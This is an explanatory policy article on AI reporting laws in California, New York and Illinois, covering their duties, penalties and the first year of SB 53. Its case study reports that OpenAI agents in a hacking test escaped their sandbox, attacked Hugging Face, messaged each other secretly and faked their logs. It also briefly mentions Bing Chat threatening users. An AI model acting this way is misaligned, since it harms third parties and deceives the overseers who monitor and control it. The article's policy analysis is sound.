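# Reporting and Information-Gathering Powers as a First Step in AI Oversight

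## What does it mean to begin AI oversight with reporting duties?

A reporting-first law requires companies to give a regulator information about an activity but grants the regulator little or no authority over the activity itself. Companies may have to register, publish their safety plans, or report serious incidents to the state, but they do not need the state's permission to continue the activity. Governments have started this way with several industries, including railways and coal mines, and California did so with artificial intelligence in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. All three laws apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

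The approach distinguishes between two kinds of legal power, information powers and binding powers. Information powers let a regulator make firms register, disclose, report, answer questions or open their records to inspection, while binding powers let it set standards, order changes, or block or stop an activity. Supporters of reporting-first laws hope that officials will use information powers to learn what binding powers they need, and that lawmakers will then grant those powers.

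### A ladder of powers

Regulatory powers run roughly from light to heavy, like the rungs of a ladder.

| Power | Kind | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Information | A driver puts a car on the state's register. |
| Public disclosure | Information | A food company prints nutrition facts on the packet. |
| Incident reporting | Information | A clinic reports a patient's bad reaction to a vaccine. |
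| Compelled answers | Information | A tax office demands a shopkeeper's receipts and an explanation. |
| Inspection or audit | Information | A health inspector walks into a restaurant kitchen. |
| Rulemaking | Binding | A state writes a building code that limits how high a stair may rise. |
| Corrective orders | Binding | A safety agency orders a carmaker to recall cars with bad brakes. |
| Power to block or stop | Binding | A drug agency keeps a new pill off the market. |

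In practice, laws skip stages of oversight, and the names of the stages can mislead. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency studies the toxicity first and can refuse, so this registration is really a licence. Fines are separate from these stages, because a state can fine a company for a missing report and still have no say over what the company builds.

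### Why regulators know less than developers

A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of this information stays inside the company, and some of it is proprietary. Outsiders cannot easily rebuild a model to check, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than anything they sell, so an official who studies only public products is looking at older technology.

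Voluntary disclosure has filled little of the information gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index in which 14 major developers averaged transparency scores of 34% for training data, 31% for steps to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of their models in use. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published an account of its cause. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses that episode to show that some lessons cannot be learned unless disclosure is required. The paper adds that the evidence may not exist at all, because lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down the dangers of their products in documents that could turn up in court. A duty to document risks would counter that incentive.

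A regulator without information powers may also be unable to tell whether it has authority over a company. Normally an agency establishes this first, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how this sequence fails for models that developers use only internally. To know whether the law covers such a model, the agency needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it, but the agency has no authority to ask until it can show that the law applies.

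### The evidence dilemma

Regulators' ignorance matters more because waiting to learn more is risky. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime.

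Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of earlier computer systems. Casper and colleagues reply that waiting does not produce evidence about those risks. They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that limited evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

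This argument seems right for the lightest duties. If a state makes too many companies register, the result is some unnecessary paperwork. The argument is less clearly right for all 15 of the paper's evidence-seeking measures, which include risk assessments by independent third parties. Those take money, staff and access to the model. California started with heavier duties but ended up with the lightest ones, where the argument is strongest.

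### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, went far beyond reporting duties. It passed the legislature in 2024. A later bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes its provisions. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, updated the law's scope by regulation and set auditing standards. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut the whole system down. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could have sought an injunction. If a model caused harm, penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for repeat offences.

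The bill met fierce opposition. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) identifies three especially controversial provisions: new liability for developers, the shutdown requirement, and a duty on cloud companies to monitor what their customers were training. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed the bill, warning that its liability provisions would stifle small companies, according to the news site Transformer in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

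Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". These two demands are in tension in the way the evidence dilemma describes.

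Newsom then asked three experts to study the question: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group published the California Report in June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill. Its principle was "trust but verify", which meant relying on developers' knowledge of their own technology while having independent parties check their claims. The report based its case for checking largely on history. Researchers at ExxonMobil had modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of the science. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on those harms.

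Bommasani and colleagues recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and an incident reporting system. They described incident reporting as a starting point for regulation. It can show officials where their existing authority is enough and where they need more, even if it places no further requirements on anyone. They advised starting with a narrow list of reportable harms and revising it as reports came in.

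Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took up much of this. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, as the statute defines them. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, includes a statement by Li, Chayes and Cuéllar that the law "moves us towards" their principles. That wording fits, because the legislature had cut much of the verification from the bill. Late amendments removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology sends the legislature yearly recommendations.

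Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it focused on the largest models, yet SB 53 kept the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two bills differed mainly in the powers they granted.

### Four claims in a chain

A year after SB 53 became law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) described the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks "to inform future policies" and called the law a "critical first step". Cuéllar and several others who worked on the California Report also worked on *Trust but Verify*, so it is good evidence of what the designers intended but weaker evidence that the plan will succeed.

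A plan to begin AI oversight with reporting duties succeeds only if reports arrive, the regulator understands them, that knowledge creates demand for further powers, and those powers come in time. Each step matters only if the earlier ones have succeeded, so the odds of overall success shrink quickly. If each step had an 80% chance once the previous steps had succeeded, the plan would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Nobody has measured the real odds, but a plan can be more likely to fail than succeed even when each step is likely to work.

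A reporting duty works only if a company notices an event, decides that the law requires reporting it, and files the report. The California Report cites evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, an old and familiar duty. A further weakness of SB 53 is that developers do not have to register, so, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes, the state has to find out for itself which companies the law covers.

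Understanding the reports takes staff and money. The California Report cites an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reporting programme will cost billions of dollars over ten years. A loose definition of an incident adds to the difficulty because important reports get lost among trivial ones. Even a careful, honest report can be hard for a competent official to interpret. Benchmarks often fail to capture the capabilities that matter, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, and it is hard to translate a score into a level of risk. Incident reports also describe only failures, so an official who has never seen a developer's normal operations has little to compare them with.

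Evidence of harm does not automatically lead to strong regulation. Strong studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General formally accepted the link in 1964. The first regulation, in 1966, required only one line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and against anything stronger. Reports on AI might instead show little harm, which would give lawmakers no reason to go further. That is a good result if the reports are accurate, because the state has avoided a needless rule, but if they have missed the danger, the law has produced the false sense of security that Newsom saw in SB 1047.

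Timing may be the hardest part. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government didn't require belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. *The Closing Window* says governments need to know when to restrain development before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system and before AI can automate AI research.

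People disagree about reporting-first laws partly because they expect different steps to fail. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported SB 53 and wrote to the legislature that the bill would formalize practices it and many of its competitors already followed. This suggests that the law was feasible, but also that it required little new from those companies. Some critics object that reporting duties are a slippery slope to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that the duties could lead there, but reply that this would happen only because the information had persuaded policymakers. People who fear heavier regulation and people who hope for stronger powers are making much the same prediction. SB 53's recorded opponents mostly had other complaints, such as paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

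Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks SB 53 is too weak to copy nationally. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a good first step for transparency but objects that it has no systematic way to verify compliance, no minimum standard for safety plans and no emergency powers. The removal of the audits supports the first objection. ARI is less worried about California itself, because the state's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend the law if it proves inadequate. Congress can take years to update a statute even when there is general agreement that it should, so a federal copy of SB 53 might not go beyond reporting and disclosure for a long time.

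## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois adopted most of its definitions and duties, often word for word, and added some of their own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, and, after negotiations with lawmakers, signed amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The Illinois House had passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Both newer laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but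 Illinois's requirements for safety plans and audits start a year later.

### Which companies and which risks

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶ operations that make a model a frontier model. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has many more duties. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The laws don't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them.

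Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which all three states define in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
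2. It commits a cyberattack, or what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It escapes the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would not meet this definition, however large the total harm. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere.

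### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the plan. They include how the company decides that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, what it does then, how it guards unreleased models against theft, and when it brings in outside assessors. The company must review the plan every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

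The laws let each company set its own danger thresholds and choose its own safeguards. But a large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, so its once-voluntary commitments become enforceable. This also gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments, which are harder to violate. A company could even weaken its framework legally, provided it published the new version and a justification.

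New York's wording is slightly stricter. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. The stricter wording could give New York officials grounds to object to a framework made up of generalities, although *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' framework requirements identical.

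The second public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Leading companies already publish "system cards" about their models, and a system card that contains the required information satisfies the duty. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

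Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. None of the three laws expressly gives the state agency the right to read that text. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

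### Models used inside the company

A developer does not have to produce a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using such a model, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws. SB 53 would originally have made the assessments public, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

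Officials will learn from the summaries what a company concluded, but not necessarily how it tested the model or what the raw results were. California lets the company choose another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the state in writing, whereas in New York the state must agree to the change. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that companies consider negotiating for less frequent summaries.

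### What counts as a critical safety incident

All frontier developers, large or small, must report critical safety incidents. The definition has four parts, which are the same in all three states:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if someone dies or is injured as a result. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model.
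2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The most natural reading is that a disaster of the size described above has already happened.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". One injury is enough.
4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

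The first three parts require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, and by then the state could do little about it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause harm. A broader definition remains in the bill's whistleblower chapter, where a theft of weights also counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to property loss.

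Only the fourth part covers near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and its conditions are open to interpretation. For example, it is unclear how the exception for evaluations applies when a test is meant to elicit hacking rather than deception. This question matters for the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

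California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can begin earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that strongly suspects an incident but is still investigating would therefore have to report it in New York, while in California it could argue that it had not yet discovered one. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a 72-hour window that SB 53 left out, according to the law firm ZwillGen. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

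The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can report incidents too. In California they use the same online portal as the companies, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports.

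### Registration, whistleblowers and audits

New York and Illinois require large developers to identify themselves, which California's law does not. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the amended RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contact people. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. Companies renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. They also share the cost of running the programme, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed.

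As with a licence, a company may not operate without a statement, but neither law lets officials refuse one on safety grounds. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Whistleblower rules also let the state learn of problems without relying on the company's judgement. California protects employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, though late amendments excluded contractors. These employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that catastrophic risk is creating a "specific and substantial danger", or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made a report and quarterly updates to officers and directors.

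Illinois has similar rules and also lets employees report to its emergency agency. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules. SB 53 and the Illinois act both require the anonymous channel and the regular updates, although DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's protections as stronger than California's because of them. California's law is stronger in one respect, because once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The Illinois act has no such clause, though it leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in place.

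The main new requirement in the Illinois law is an audit. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

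The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has done what its framework and the law's disclosure rules require, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which makes them sound more demanding than they are. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor has no direct duty to check whether the company reported every incident. Officials are entitled only to the redacted audit report, so a private auditor may know more about a developer than the state does.

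Even so, this is the strongest check in any of the three laws. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, and New York removed one from the RAISE Act. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes New York's decision to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. It adds that technology lobbyists also fought hard against the Illinois bill, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

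### What the agencies can do with the information

Cal OES must review developers' incident reports. It may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and from January 1, 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, combined information. SB 53 covers so few companies that anonymizing the reports may remove much of the useful detail. The agency can write regulations only to designate federal reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's. The law gives it no power to require answers to follow-up questions, inspect a developer, impose a fine or order a change. Cal OES receives incident reports without a registration requirement, which would normally come first.

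New York's office, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can go further. Each disclosure statement names contact people responsible for receiving the office's inquiries, so lawmakers evidently expected it to ask questions. The act doesn't directly oblige companies to answer, but the office could create that duty with one regulation. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the section on the office's regulations, lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including information after an incident.

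Rulemaking is normally a binding power, but New York's version mainly lets the office demand more information. The office can also write rules "as needed" to carry out the act, and could perhaps use this power to define how detailed a framework must be. It would have a much weaker legal basis for setting a safety standard for the models themselves, because the act contains no such standard to carry out.

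The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security has no comparable rulemaking power under SB 315. It shares incident reports with the attorney general, who receives them directly from developers. The law provides for audits by private auditors rather than by the state. New York's office and the Illinois agency can each impose the $1,000-a-day fine after a hearing.

None of the three laws lets an agency delay a release, require a safeguard or shut down a model. Officials in all three states keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

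| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Agency can add reporting duties | No | Yes | No |
| Agency can fine | No | $1,000 a day, for registration failures | $1,000 a day, for registration failures |
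| Maximum penalty in court | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Agency recommends changes to the law | No | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |

The last row bears on whether reporting will lead to stronger powers. New York's office and the Illinois agency must include any recommended changes to the law in their yearly reports, so each can ask for more authority every year. Cal OES has no such duty. California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, but only about which models and developers the law should cover, and it doesn't receive the incident reports unless someone passes them on.

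The states may also struggle to combine what they learn. New York's office can share incident reports with "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include other states. The California and Illinois laws mention the federal government and state agencies, but not other states' governments.

### How large are the penalties?

Apart from the daily registration fines, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these reporting rules, and must do so in court. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements, breaches of a company's own framework and, in Illinois, a missing audit.

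These penalties are tiny relative to the largest companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $128,000 a minute, so a $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes' revenue and a $3 million penalty about 23 minutes'. If Anthropic failed to register for a whole year, the daily fines would total $365,000, or less than three minutes' revenue.

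Under SB 1047, the 10% penalty for a model whose training computation cost $300 million would have been $30 million, or nearly four hours of Anthropic's revenue. That is still modest, but it would have grown with the size of the model.

The limits apply to each violation, and the laws don't explain how to count violations, so a long-running breach might cost more than the limit for one. A company could also lose customers over a public lawsuit. Still, a developer that weighed only the penalty against the embarrassment of reporting a serious incident would have a strong reason to stay silent.

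Smaller frontier developers face even less risk of penalties. They must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but the court penalties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that had trained a frontier model but earned less than $500 million could ignore the incident reporting duty without facing a court penalty under these laws.

### New York's new office

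New York's amendments brought the RAISE Act much closer to SB 53. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an audit requirement that the state later dropped. Large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted report and send it to the state's homeland security division. The amendments also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power. Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

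In return, New York got a dedicated office that can write rules and is funded by the companies it oversees. This may prove a reasonable trade. An audit would have checked compliance from the start, but the office can extend its reporting rules without waiting for the legislature. To use that power well, it needs staff who can decide what to ask for.

*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the New York office's first full-time appointment on September 21, 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect. By mid-November the office had been named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust and had opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. On November 17, Attorney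 General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes the unit's purpose as protecting New Yorkers' safety and privacy from potential harms of AI, which is broader than preventing catastrophic risk.

When Hochul announced the first hire, she said the state could also require stronger safeguards, such as an AI "kill switch". The RAISE Act doesn't mention one, so the office would probably need a new law before it could require one.

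## What did California learn in the first year of its law?

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws with a record so far. Its first major test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. California's emergency office concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the event. The state learned about it mainly from company announcements, outside researchers and an investigation that did not depend on SB 53.

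### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was running an internal test of how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get information that would help them do well on the test.

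Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that a later investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

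The financial damage was limited and nobody was physically hurt. Those two facts decide most of the legal question.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

A developer must report an event that meets any one of the four parts of the definition of a critical safety incident. To meet the fourth part, an event must satisfy each of several conditions.

| Part of the definition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
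| 1. Access to or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| 2. Harm from a catastrophic risk | No deaths, and damage far below $1 billion | No |
| 3. Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| 4a. Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | The agents escaped the sandbox and faked parts of their logs | Probably |
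| 4b. Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The agents were taking a test of hacking ability | Disputed |
| 4c. Materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents attacked an outside company without human direction | Disputed |

When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the case in July, they were unsure whether even the deception condition was met. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, but they may just have been using every available means to solve the task. Public accounts did not yet show whether they had tried to hide this. In late August METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a very clear case of deceiving a monitor, so the deception condition now looks much easier to meet.

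It is harder to tell whether the exception for evaluations applies. KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

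Their reading fits the wording better. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and a test of hacking is not necessarily a test of deception. KQED's description of the event also supports their reading, since OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or break into another company's servers. The exception more naturally fits another test described in the KQED article. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from its closed environment and get in touch, and the model succeeded.

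OpenAI could reply that hacking consists largely of getting around controls, so a hacking test with the filters off is designed to elicit that behavior. This might excuse the escape from the sandbox, but it is less convincing for the faked logs. The broad reading, which would exempt all tests, would also hide the escapes that officials most need to hear about, because developers often test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

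Arnold and Llerena expect the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, and a break-in that did little damage is very different from one that kills more than 50 people. But there is a reasonable case that the condition was met, because the agents did two of the three things listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they escaped their developer's control. It is unclear whether doing this on a small scale demonstrates a greater risk of doing it on a disastrous one. SB 53 sets no standard for "materially increased", so a company that prefers not to report has plenty of room to argue that it doesn't have to.

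The state reached the same conclusion as OpenAI. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. An agency spokesperson later said the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, but this incident was unusual because the company's own models carried out the attack.

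Snow testified about two weeks before METR published its findings, so the official judgement that the law did not apply came before some of the best public evidence on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena had warned of this problem in July. SB 53 entitles officials to a report only if an event involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe, but they may need detailed information to tell whether it did. Both favour a wider reporting trigger.

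The state would not have learned much from a wider reporting trigger alone, because OpenAI had already published more than SB 53 requires in its short incident report. Arnold and Llerena list questions that remained open after OpenAI's first account: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and how long it took to notice this one. A developer could comply fully with SB 53's reporting duty without answering any of these questions.

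### What reached the state's portal?

Cal OES does not list the number of submissions, or the staff or budget assigned to the work, on the public page for its reporting portal. SB 53 did not give the agency developer fees like those that will fund New York's office.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agency has received nothing or has received useful reports and kept them confidential. Legislators do not seem to know much more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee that analysed the bill before it passed, told the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." According to Mission Local, she also called it "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the legislature passed the law. If so, lawmakers should have expected no reports in the early months.

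The internal-use summaries could have been more useful in this case. The July incident involved an unreleased model inside OpenAI, and these summaries are the part of SB 53 meant to inform the state about such models. On the standard three-month schedule, a large developer could have owed the state two summaries by the end of June. Any summaries OpenAI sent are confidential, so the public can't tell whether they mentioned the danger of agents escaping during tests.

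The state could also receive very little information under this duty, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the assessments that developers must summarize. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a rule gives companies an incentive to assess less, because those that look less carefully have less to report.

### The published frameworks and the Midas Project's complaints

Safety frameworks are the most visible product of the law, since anyone can read them, but they are also the part companies control most. According to KQED, the AI Safety Index, a rating of leading AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. SB 53 permits such changes and may even encourage them, although commercial competition could explain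 them just as well.

Once a company has published a framework, outsiders can check whether the company follows it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. The first complaint, made in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, concerned a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that this was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

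OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Encode is not neutral on SB 53, since *Artificial intelligence models*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, names it as one of three sponsors.

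An official trying to settle this dispute would have to interpret the company's document and then judge whether the model could work independently for long periods. A lawyer could do the first, but the second requires technical staff and probably access to the model, and SB 53 provides neither. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

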